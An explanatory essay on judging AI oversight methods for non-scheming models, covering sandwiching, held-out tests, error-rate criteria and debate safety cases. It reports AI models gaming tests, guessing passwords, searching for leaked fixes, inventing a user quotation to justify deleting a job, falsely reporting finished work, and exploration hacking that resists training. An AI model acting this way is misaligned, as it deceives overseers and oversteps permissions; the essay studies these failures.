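# How to judge whether AI oversight is good enough for models that are not scheming

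## What an oversight method is and what it means to call it adequate

An oversight method is a procedure for judging what an AI system does. Examples include having a programmer read code written by a model before it ships, running automatic tests on the code, and having a second AI model score it. The method includes every person, AI assistant and tool that contributes to the verdict. The overseer is the person, model or combination of the two that gives the verdict. Researchers call the model being judged the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

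Much of the research on AI oversight is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of training a model well with a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. According to the same paper, nobody has documented a leading AI company using the field's protocols in production. Companies use simpler methods: tests, human reviewers, and AI models that check other AI models. For any of these methods, the question is what evidence would show that it is good enough for the task it is used for.

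### Why outputs need judging, and what the judgement is for

Oversight methods are needed partly because of the volume of AI output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. By the end of the study, in April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests (proposed changes to its code) were labelled as AI-authored. Each human reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers were increasingly approving changes without comment. The rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but reversals only reflect faults that somebody noticed.

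The company does not look unusual. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

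The difficulty of the task also matters. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks lack them, and reasonable experts may disagree about the results. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. But people make systematic errors in judging other fuzzy tasks, and an overseer can then be confidently mistaken for a long time. Writing code is near the crisp end, but it is less crisp than it seems, because code can pass its tests and still be incorrect.

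People put an overseer's judgement to three uses, and a mistake costs something different in each.

The first use of oversight is as a training reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the aim as accurate supervision during training, even on tasks too complex for people to check directly. A mistaken reward teaches the policy to produce more outputs like the bad one it rewarded. In a case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a small fraction of the training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password. Guessing a common password could get the model past the screen, so the reward favoured guessing. Anthropic then built new tasks without this flaw, and every Anthropic production model tested on them still guessed at credentials in every attempt. An audit found that around half of the company's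 computer-use training environments either rewarded such tricks or made them possible.

An overseer can also serve as a filter, which stops bad outputs and lets the rest pass. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a setting of this kind, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) checks the riskier commands before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving a command. If the classifier passes a dangerous command, the command runs, whereas blocking a harmless one usually only makes the agent retry once.

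The last use of a verdict is to decide whether to rely on a model's work, for example whether a team can stop reading its model's code line by line. Bowkis and colleagues consider a much larger decision of this kind. In their scenario, AI agents research whether the next AI model is safe, and people combine that research into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not working against them. People find out about a misjudged command once it does damage, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

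One overseer may serve all of these purposes at once, and it can be good enough for one and not for another.

### Models that do not scheme

Much of the worry about overseeing AI concerns models that set out to defeat their overseers. Bowkis and colleagues call a model scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Other writers use the word more narrowly, for a model that behaves well in training to gain power later. Even under the broader definition, a model can commit isolated acts of misbehaviour, including reward hacking, without scheming.

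We assume that the model does not scheme. How to establish that is a separate problem. Such a model still makes mistakes and exploits flaws in its feedback.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without completing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains how this happens in coding. A typical training task gives the model a real software project from before a bug was fixed, along with a description of the bug. The reward depends on hidden tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Passing these tests only approximates a correct fix, so a model can earn the reward in unintended ways. It can delete or alter the tests, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or make the program exit early and report success. It can also search the project's version history for the fix that a human programmer later made, and copy it.

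Gui tested how common that last habit is. He gave eight coding models 20 repair tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, and ran each model three times on each task. Nearly every model searched for an existing answer, although he had removed the later history and cut off the network so that there was none to find. Some started with the project's branches, then searched raw storage that programmers rarely touch, and finally searched the whole disk. The attempts clustered on the hardest tasks. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, was the baseline and made no such attempts, apart from one query about installed packages that Gui reads as ordinary engineering.

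A model can take shortcuts without having a hidden objective. In one run, a model recalled that a repair for the fault existed, tried to download it, checked whether the connection was down, looked for later branches, and then worked out the repair from the code. It described each step in its written reasoning as it went. This shortcut-taking was fairly open, and an overseer who read the record would have caught it, but one who looked only at the test results might have missed it.

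How often models cheat or misreport their work depends heavily on the task. Bowkis and colleagues tested models under extreme conditions, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. In the more ordinary training tasks that Anthropic screened, its recent models tried to get answers from outside the task's own materials in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. These attempts rarely earned reward. On a large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, and in 0.18% its final report contradicted what it had done.

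Some cases come close to scheming. In one that Anthropic describes, Fable 5.1 needed computing power for an experiment and tried to free some by deleting another job. The deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user. Anthropic interprets this as deception but not scheming, because the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. Anthropic's monitoring found such circumventions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it examined, and found no long-running strategic deception.

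Honest error is more common. Anthropic tuned its command filter mainly to catch two kinds of behaviour: overeager actions, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow, and mistakes about what an action will affect. In one incident, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else.

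A well-meaning model's errors are also likely to be hard to catch. Training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues add that models make mistakes no person would make, and reviewers do not think to look for them. Their example is a research agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file scheming_test.py, so the model under test can see what the test is for.

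### Local adequacy

Whether an oversight method is good enough depends on what it is for. One useful narrower standard, from 2023, is local adequacy. A method is locally adequate for a particular model in a particular setting if it can recognise the actions the model takes there that the model knows would do harm.

Under that definition, an oversight method is adequate only for a particular model and setting. A result for this year's model does not carry over to its successor, which may write code the same reviewers cannot follow. Likewise, a procedure that works for programming help may fail for writing advice, where the likely faults are different. The definition also covers only harms the model can recognise. Nobody can fairly blame an overseer for missing what neither it nor the model could have foreseen, and the dangerous gap is where the model can recognise a problem its overseer cannot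 see.

But that clause leaves out many of the harms that a model can cause without scheming. An agent that deletes a shared database because it believes the database is a disposable copy does not know that it is doing harm. A method could miss every such mistake and still be locally adequate. Local adequacy is therefore a necessary part of what most users want, but it is not enough for those who care about ordinary errors.

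### An example with numbers

Suppose a coding model submits 10,000 changes a week to a large company's software. Of these, 100 are seriously faulty and 9,900 are sound. An overseer approves or rejects each one. It rejects 90 of the faulty changes and 99 of the sound ones.

| | Overseer approves | Overseer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Sound changes | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |
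| Total | 9,811 | 189 | 10,000 |

The overseer judges 90 faulty changes and 9,801 sound ones correctly, so its accuracy is 9,891 out of 10,000, or 98.91%. An overseer that approved every change would be wrong only about the 100 faulty ones, so its accuracy would be higher, at 99%, even though it would catch no faults.

The overseer and the rubber stamp differ in their miss rates and false alarm rates. The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that the overseer approves, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The rubber stamp approves everything, so its miss rate is 100% and its false alarm rate is zero.

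The consequences of those rates depend on how the company uses the verdicts. If the verdicts only filter changes, then each week ten faulty changes reach the company's software and somebody has to recheck 189 rejected changes, more than half of which were fine. If the verdicts serve as reward, the ten approvals also reinforce faults of that kind in the policy. And if the company wants to stop reading approved changes, it needs to know how bad the worst of the ten could be, which neither rate measures.

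Real overseers face the same trade-off between the two errors. Anthropic's command filter has a quick first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first blocks. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real commands from its own staff, which it treats as harmless, and on a separate set of 52 overeager actions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the staff commands and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. That miss rate is a rough estimate, since it comes from about nine misses in 52 actions.

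Measuring both rates also requires knowing which outputs are bad. Testers score an overseer against reference answers, which are judgements or facts they trust more than the overseer's verdict, but reference answers can be wrong too. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on software repairs, some of them plausible but wrong. The reviewers rejected 27 repairs that were correct according to the reference answers. In 18 of those cases, they had pointed to a real defect that the official repair also had.

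### What would count as evidence

Anthropic has had to decide in practice whether its filter was good enough. Its engineers wrote that whether the 17% miss rate was acceptable depended on what users had been doing before. It was a clear gain for those who had switched off all checks, but arguably a loss for those who read every command with care. In August 2026 the company made the filter the default for most of its individual and team customers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the filter had to be at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. In a trial, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the filter stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

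Besides comparing an overseer with what people would otherwise do, researchers propose several other kinds of evidence. Held-out performance is how well the overseer does on cases not used to build it. Errors on hard cases show how well it handles the subtlest faults, which an average over mostly easy cases can hide. Agreement with experts measures how often its verdicts match those of better-informed judges, as in sandwiching, where weaker judges oversee tasks that stronger experts can check. Robustness to training is whether its verdicts stay accurate once a policy has learned to score well on them. Calibration is whether its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence.

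People who accept all of these as relevant still disagree about how much is enough. Some think held-out testing is enough for a model that does not scheme, since such a model has no plan to behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Others think test results are hard to interpret until someone specifies the intended use, and that a method is adequate when its error rates are acceptable for that use. The most pessimistic view is that good test results can mislead even without scheming, because the faults that survive training and review tend to be ones the tests also miss.

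## The view that held-out testing suffices for models that do not scheme

The simplest way to test an oversight method is to try it on work whose right answers are already known. The testers run the method as they would in real use, hide the answers from every person and model taking part, and then compare the method's verdicts with the answers. On the most optimistic view, this is enough to judge whether oversight is adequate for a model that does not scheme, if the test work closely resembles the real work.

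### Why a test should predict real use

A scheming model that recognises a test can do good work there, so that people come to trust a weak oversight method, and save its sabotage for the work that matters. A model without a hidden objective may recognise the test just as easily, but it has no hidden plan that would lead it to behave differently. Its faults come from ignorance, carelessness and habits that training rewarded, so they should appear in the test too. For example, a coding model that has learned to make code pass its tests without fixing the bug will probably do the same with last year's bugs, for which the correct fix is known.

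The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let U stand for how well things turn out, counting both the usefulness of the model's work and the harm it does. The expected value of U, written E[U], is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It splits into two parts:

E[U] = P(no scheming) × E[U | no scheming] + P(scheming) × E[U | scheming]

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is worth 100 points to its users if it does not scheme and −1,000 points if it does, and that the chance of scheming is 5%. The expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45 points. Held-out tests help researchers estimate the 100-point value. If the tests show that the overseer misses more faults than expected, that value might fall to 60 and the expected value to 7. The tests give little information about the 1,000-point loss or the 5%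 chance of scheming, so researchers need other methods to estimate those.

If we assume that the model does not scheme, the second part drops out and we only need to estimate E[U | no scheming]. The essay *can we safely automate alignment research* divides the problem similarly, first covering the ways people can misjudge an AI's research when no model is scheming, and then adding scheming.

### Sandwiching

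A held-out test needs someone who knows more than the overseer, which is a problem if the method is meant to oversee models that know more than anyone. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested a way to practise before such models exist. Her example was the language model GPT-3, which had absorbed a great deal of medical text but tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. She proposed to "sandwich" such a model between people who know less than it does about a task and people who know more. The less expert group tries to get good work out of the model, using whatever tools help, and the experts then check how close the result comes to their own standard. In one version, people who cannot code train a coding model.

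The experts and any data from them have to stay out of the training completely. Otherwise the test would partly measure the experts' help, which will not be available once models surpass them. Cotra argued that if the same tools worked in several subjects and for judges at several skill levels, there would be no particular reason for them to stop working when a model became slightly better than the best human.

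One reader doubted the proposal, giving the example of a business owner who needs a contract. She knows what she wants but not the law, and her lawyer knows the law but not quite what she wants. People have had this problem for centuries, yet an owner who is also a legal expert still tends to get a better contract. This is a good reason to expect many oversight methods to fail a sandwiching test, but it is a weak objection to the test, which is meant to detect such failures.

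*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and experts score it only after that. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. They want a technique that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt without expert feedback, because in real use there will be no outer loop to correct them.

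Their own trial was simpler. Participants could talk to a chat model but not retrain it, and the researchers used published answer keys instead of experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

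| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Participants working with the model scored higher than either the model alone or participants without help, but well below the experts. They also became overconfident. When their pooled confidence in an answer was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, the answer was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

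Two features of the trial probably made the method look better than it was. The researchers told participants the right answer after every question, so participants didn't have to work out for themselves whether their approach was reliable. They also excluded one participant per task who did so well alone (84% and 89%) that they hardly counted as a non-expert. This was reasonable for a sandwiching experiment, but it made cases in which the model's help was useless harder to see.

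These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because sandwiching requires a model that performs worse than the experts, and models now often perform better on difficult exam-style questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on hard biology problems as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

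*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the same reversal in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the person was stronger, the pair did better than either one alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Most of this evidence concerns people doing tasks, and judging somebody else's work may be different. Still, a company that puts a human reviewer over a strong AI reviewer has to test the two together, because it cannot assume that the human improves the verdicts.

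Researchers still use the design on tasks where experts outperform models. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user who lacks software expertise guides a model in writing a document. An expert takes no part in the work and judges only how well the finished document matches what the user wanted. The method's score is the gap between what the user achieves and what expert supervision would have achieved.

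A simpler version of this approach is already used to accept AI judges. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a pipeline that first checks whether experts apply their own standards consistently, then scores the AI judge against held-out expert labels. The judge passes if its F1 score exceeds 0.70. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real faults it catches), and is low if either is low.

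In the coding example, such a threshold can fail an overseer that catches more serious faults and pass one that catches fewer. The example's overseer rejects 189 changes, including 90 of the 100 seriously faulty ones. Its F1 for finding faults is 2 × 90 / (189 + 100), or 0.62, so it fails. A more lenient overseer that rejects 70 changes, 60 of them seriously faulty, scores 2 × 60 / (70 + 100), or 0.71, and passes, even though it lets through 40 seriously faulty changes each week instead of ten. Held-out testing measured both scores accurately, but the threshold had no connection with what the company cares about.

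### String theory as a stand-in

In ordinary sandwiching, the judges in the test are weaker than the people who will oversee the AI in real use. A variant called task sandwiching uses judges as capable as those people but tests them on a different subject.

Suppose a company wants its strongest model to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The best alignment researchers will judge its work. But the field is young, they understand much less of it than they would like, and nobody knows enough to check them. String theory, a branch of theoretical physics, has had decades of work and has real experts. The company could proceed as follows:

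1. Remove string theory from the model's training data, so that the model has to work things out and cannot recite them.
2. Find overseers who know about as much string theory as the best alignment researchers know about alignment, which is not much.
3. Train the model to do string theory research, using exactly the procedure planned for alignment research, with these overseers supplying the judgements.
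4. Compare the model's work with what string theorists know, using the material withheld at the start.

If the overseers arrive at sound physics, the procedure has worked on the model the company plans to use, under conditions much like the real ones. If they arrive at convincing nonsense, the company has discovered the failure where it does little damage. Success in several unrelated fields would be better evidence than success in one.

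The software company could do something similar if it wanted to know whether its reviewers can judge changes to a new payment system that nobody yet understands well. It could take an old system whose faults have come to light over ten years, keep that system's code and bug reports out of the model's training, and appoint reviewers who have never worked on it. It could then check the reviewers' judgments against the old bug reports.

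Task sandwiching is hard to run. String theory shares its mathematics and many of its papers with neighbouring fields, so it would be hard to remove cleanly from the training data. The company would also have to choose the field before training the model, because it cannot easily remove the knowledge afterwards.

An oversight method that does well in a mature field, where experts share standards, might do badly in an immature one, where they do not. Another reader of Cotra's proposal pointed out that experts largely agree on what counts as good medical advice but disagree much more about what a well-behaved AI should do. Bowkis and colleagues raise a related problem for safety research. Even after people split a hard question into smaller ones, some of the parts remain matters of judgement, such as how much weight an experiment deserves.

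### Where the trusted answers come from

Task sandwiching is one way to obtain answers that the overseer lacks. Several cheaper ones exist, and they reveal different errors.

One option is to take a subject that some people know well and restrict what the overseer knows about it. For example, mathematicians working in a new subfield may be unable to tell whether a model's answers there are right. Testers could instead ask the model about number theory, have mathematicians from other areas judge the answers, and have number theorists check those judgements. The five-minute limit on QuALITY was a simple version of this, since it made good readers worse at judging answers. Such a test measures how much harm a particular gap in knowledge does, but it cannot show that the artificial gap resembles the natural one. A hurried reader knows which pages he skipped, while a mathematician in a new subfield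 may hold false beliefs that nobody has had a chance to correct.

Backtesting uses the past in the same way. To test a method for judging political forecasts, testers can pick a past situation, give the overseer only the information available at the time, and score its verdicts against what happened next. This is valuable because the answers do not depend on expert judgment, which is sometimes very unreliable. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked experts to predict the results of 50 past A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of a page and measures which does better. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. A majority vote of 15 experts got 24 of the 50 right, and even the experts' confident answers were right only 49.3% of the time. Fifty tests is a small sample, but the result fits an earlier survey of more than 200 practitioners,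 who averaged 2.3 correct predictions out of eight. Scoring an AI judge by its agreement with these experts would have rewarded it for sharing their mistakes.

A backtest of the coding overseer could use code changes from three years ago and the outages and bug reports that followed. Code with unnoticed faults would still count as sound. People wrote most of those changes, and the overseer may find their mistakes easier to spot than a model's. If the overseer is an AI model that read the bug reports in training, a good score may reflect memory rather than judgement.

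Testers who don't know the right answers can still find errors by looking for contradictions. Bowman and colleagues' participants found that it helped to ask the model about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time. If the model called two incompatible answers true, the participant knew that at least one was false, even without knowing the subject.

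The same method works on overseers. Suppose the company shows its overseer 1,000 changes twice, with the files in a different order the second time, and the verdict flips on 60 of them. One verdict in each of those 60 pairs must be wrong, so at least 60 of the 2,000 verdicts, or 3%, are wrong. This is only a minimum, because the test misses any error the overseer makes both times. For example, an overseer that approves everything would never flip, however many bad changes it approved.

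The most direct method is to check a sample of the work more thoroughly than routine oversight could. The company could pick 200 of the week's changes at random and have senior engineers spend half a day on each. Because the sample is real work, the result doesn't depend on an analogy. But the check can only reveal faults that careful people find in half a day. The sample would also contain only about two seriously faulty changes, too few to measure a miss rate.

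### The cost of a judgement

Those 200 checks would take 800 hours. At the same rate, checking all 10,000 changes would take 40,000 hours a week, the full working time of 1,000 engineers.

In many cases, scalable oversight is needed because there are thousands of pieces of AI work to judge, even though a person could judge any one of them after studying it for long enough. People often describe it instead as a remedy for work that no human could understand. To review a change properly, an engineer has to know what the change was for, understand the surrounding code and look at how the model tested it. Choosing an oversight method therefore means trading the quality of the judgement against its cost. A better method gives more accurate verdicts for the same money, or equally accurate ones for less.

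An acceptance criterion therefore has to specify a time budget. "The overseer catches 90% of serious faults" is incomplete, since an engineer with enough time might manage that without any method. At five minutes per change, the company needs about 830 hours of review a week, or 21 full-time reviewers. At an hour per change, it needs 250 reviewers. The company can test the claim that the method catches 90% of serious faults at five minutes per change, as long as the overseers in the test get the same five minutes. Ideally it would test several time budgets to see how quickly the miss rate falls as reviewers get more time.

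A team may also have the resources for every judgement it needs and still receive them too late. An agent that must wait an hour for permission to run a risky command is much less useful, and training on feedback works less well if the feedback arrives after the model has changed.

The best budget also depends on what the verdicts are for. If they are used as training labels, the company can buy many cheap ones or a few careful ones for the same price. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* found that the number of labels mattered most in some conditions and their quality in others. In between, a mixture of cheap and expensive labels gave higher accuracy at a lower cost than either alone. If more capable models turn out to learn more from each example, it may be better to collect far fewer labels and spend far more on each, so a criterion written for one budget may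 not suit the next model.

### How close the test has to be

Held-out testing is persuasive only so far as the test resembles real use, and the resemblance can fail in several ways.

Held-out testing uses weak judges whose decisions experts can check, and they may be a poor model of experts whose decisions nobody can check. No one knows how weak the test judges should be, and the same question arises when a small AI model replaces them. Defenders of held-out testing reply that the gap between today's models and the dangerous models of the future is a bigger concern. This reply was stronger a few years ago. For uses such as coding, the models that people need to oversee already exist, and the choice of judges may now be the weakest part of the comparison. Task sandwiching is the better reply, because it uses the actual model and judges whose knowledge matches that of the real overseers.

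Test cases also tend to be cleaner than real work. In *Tampered ML* (2026), AI models compared two designs for a machine learning experiment that were identical except for one planted flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and their choice could depend on which design came first. They favoured specific detail and conventional practice, even when the detail was the flaw. Real proposals are harder to judge because they can have several interacting weaknesses and no flawless version to compare them with. Some design choices can only be settled by running both experiments. The researchers therefore consider their accuracy figures optimistic, and a company that tests its overseer on planted bugs should probably view its own figures the same way.

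Tests are also shorter than deployment. If a model does something disastrous once a year, a week of testing will almost certainly miss it, and a test long enough to catch it would last longer than the deployment. Testers usually respond by filling the test with situations in which a disaster is possible, such as tasks that give the model permission to delete live data. They then have to keep those situations realistic, which gets harder as the situations become more extreme.

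Held-out testing can fail because even a model that does not scheme may behave differently in a test if it is less tempted to misbehave there. A safe test has to stop the model from doing real damage. If the model cannot reach the machine that records its score, it has no reason to try, so testers do not learn whether it would tamper with a score it could reach. To make the test look easier to exploit, they can run the model in a sealed virtual machine with its own scoring system, which they watch but do not rely on. But a model that only wants a high score may still hold back because it expects to be punished for cheating. Defenders of held-out testing accept that such tests could make a model look better behaved than it is.

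### Easy to study, but not easy to fix

Even with these exceptions, there is a strong argument that problems without scheming are relatively easy to notice and study, because the model is not trying to hide them and a well-designed test will eventually reveal most of them. But people who make this argument also point out that problems that are easy to study can still be hard to solve. If nobody eliminates these failures, they will keep happening until some go uncaught.

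Developers may also train away the signs of a problem without fixing it. Suppose the software company's test reveals that its coding model often writes code to recognise the test inputs. The company trains the model not to do this, and the model then passes the same test. It may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned a way of cheating that this test does not detect. Once developers train against a test, it is no longer held out, so they need new cases and sometimes a new kind of check.

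Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes failures that fit this worry, mostly from one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often left parts of large tasks undone, played down problems and reported success. In one case the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running its functions. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because the code they tested had not changed. When the author asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the model said it had not.

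Adding an AI reviewer only partly helped. Reviewers sometimes believed a misleading write-up, even when the author had told them to look for the kind of cheating that had occurred. Their ratings could also be surprisingly poor measures of real progress, partly because runs that involved cheating achieved less but looked better.

The author had expected better behaviour after reading Anthropic's published assessments of these models. He attributes the difference partly to his unusual use of them, on long, difficult tasks with little supervision, and partly to Anthropic having fitted the models too closely to its own measures. This is one person's experience, not a controlled comparison. His first explanation would be compatible with the view that held-out testing suffices, since the tests were not close enough to his kind of work. The second would be a more serious problem for that view, because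 developers will always be tempted to improve whatever they can measure.

He forecast about a 70% chance that the failures he saw would become much rarer within a year on similar tasks. He thought similar failures would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the result. On those tasks, a held-out test has no trusted answers to compare the verdicts with, so testers have to use a stand-in such as string theory.

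## The view that adequacy is an error rate a particular use can tolerate

A held-out test can give the software company a fair estimate of its overseer's miss rate, but the company must still decide whether that rate is low enough. Missing one serious fault in ten might be fine for an internal dashboard, where a fault means a wrong chart for an afternoon, but far too high for software that moves customers' money. On this view, an oversight method is adequate for a use if the errors it lets through do less harm than that use can tolerate.

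The main appeal of this view is that it sets a standard people can argue about. An engineer or a finance director can use last year's records to challenge the claim that "a missed fault costs us about $1,000", but neither would find anything to dispute in "the overseer should be reliable". A standard of zero errors would rule out every overseer, including the human reviewers companies already rely on.

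### Low-stakes settings

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the kind of use that suits this view best. A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care instead about the model's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. Drafting replies to routine customer emails is probably low-stakes. A setting is not low-stakes if the model could quickly corrupt its own training process, because a few bad decisions would remove the means of correcting later ones.

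In a low-stakes setting, developers do not have to foresee every tricky case. If a company moves to a new programming language, its coding model may do badly for a while, but the company can retrain it on the new cases as they arrive. The total harm during this adjustment stays small as long as each mistake does little harm.

Christiano made this precise with three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can change the expected outcome, assuming that the model behaves well in every decision afterwards.
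- k is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. The model can learn from a decision in time to make the one k steps later.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The aim is for the total value of the model's work to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than O(ρk√T), where T is the number of decisions and O means "up to a constant factor". Researchers call this shortfall "regret". Because √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on regret per decision shrinks as the model makes more decisions. If the constant is 1, a decision can do at most $1,000 of damage and the delay is 100 decisions, the bound is $100 per decision after a million decisions and $10 after 100 million.

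The delay before the company learns from mistakes matters as much as the damage they do, so keeping the damage small is not enough to give it a useful guarantee. If the company retrains its model only once a week, k is 10,000, and the bound exceeds the worst possible loss until the model has submitted 100 million changes, which would take about 190 years. The real shortfall could be far smaller, since the bound is only an upper limit.

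Mathematicians can prove a bound of this form when the training problem is convex, which means roughly that training can't get stuck on a solution worse than the best one. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano expected something similar to hold anyway, because a training method that fails to find the best model also handicaps the aligned model used for comparison.

He also assumed a perfect training objective, which no overseer provides. A later version of the bound, O(ρk√T + ρε′T), adds a second term to account for this, where ε′ is the share of decisions that are still wrong after training. Suppose retraining eventually removes every fault that the company's overseer catches and leaves the ten a week that it misses. Ten faults in 10,000 decisions is an ε′ of 0.1%, and at $1,000 each they cost $10,000 a week. Further retraining with the same overseer will not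 reduce that cost, so the company has to decide whether the cost is acceptable.

### A safety case built on debate

The extended bound comes from *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on such an error rate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues look most closely at the danger that the agent produces false research.

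They would train the agent through debate, in which two AI models argue about an answer and a human judge picks the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with code review. One model writes a change, and the other claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first model traces through the function. The second narrows its objection to one call to a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can quickly check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the change.

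The safety case depends on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, the point at which neither could earn more reward by playing differently.
2. At that equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment.
4. The deployment can tolerate that rate.

To show that training is near equilibrium, a developer would need a proof that models of realistic size can play that well, and signs that further training brings little improvement. The developer would also need to show that training has not got stuck on inferior play, which Buhl and colleagues did not know how to do. They worried most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain successful strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) later showed that models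 fine-tuned to do this can resist training. Exploration hacking is deliberate, so a model that does not scheme should not do it. But ordinary training can still get stuck on a mediocre strategy, and the safety case has no good evidence that this has not happened either.

The link between equilibrium and correct answers is less direct. Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. That would be impractical to run, so a real debate follows only one line of argument, much as a single game of Go follows one sequence of moves and still gives evidence about who plays better. The developer has to prove that the real debate reaches nearly the same answers as the exhaustive one, and then argue that the exhaustive one would reach correct answers.

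Work on the proof has progressed. In older forms of debate, a dishonest model could break an easy question into many hard parts, hide an error in one of them, and win because its opponent could not find it. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. If an error seems likely somewhere, it can give low probabilities, and the first model gains only by showing that a particular estimate is wrong. The main result is that, near equilibrium, the first model answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a tolerance that the designers choose. To keep the error rate below 0.1%, they would set ε at 0.02%. Halving ε quadruples the bound on the computation the opponent needs.

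The result holds only if the models can answer the smaller questions and the argument is stable, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of its parts do not overturn the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a few flawed studies will not change the majority. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error. It is still unclear whether real research questions are stable, and Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence on that point blank.

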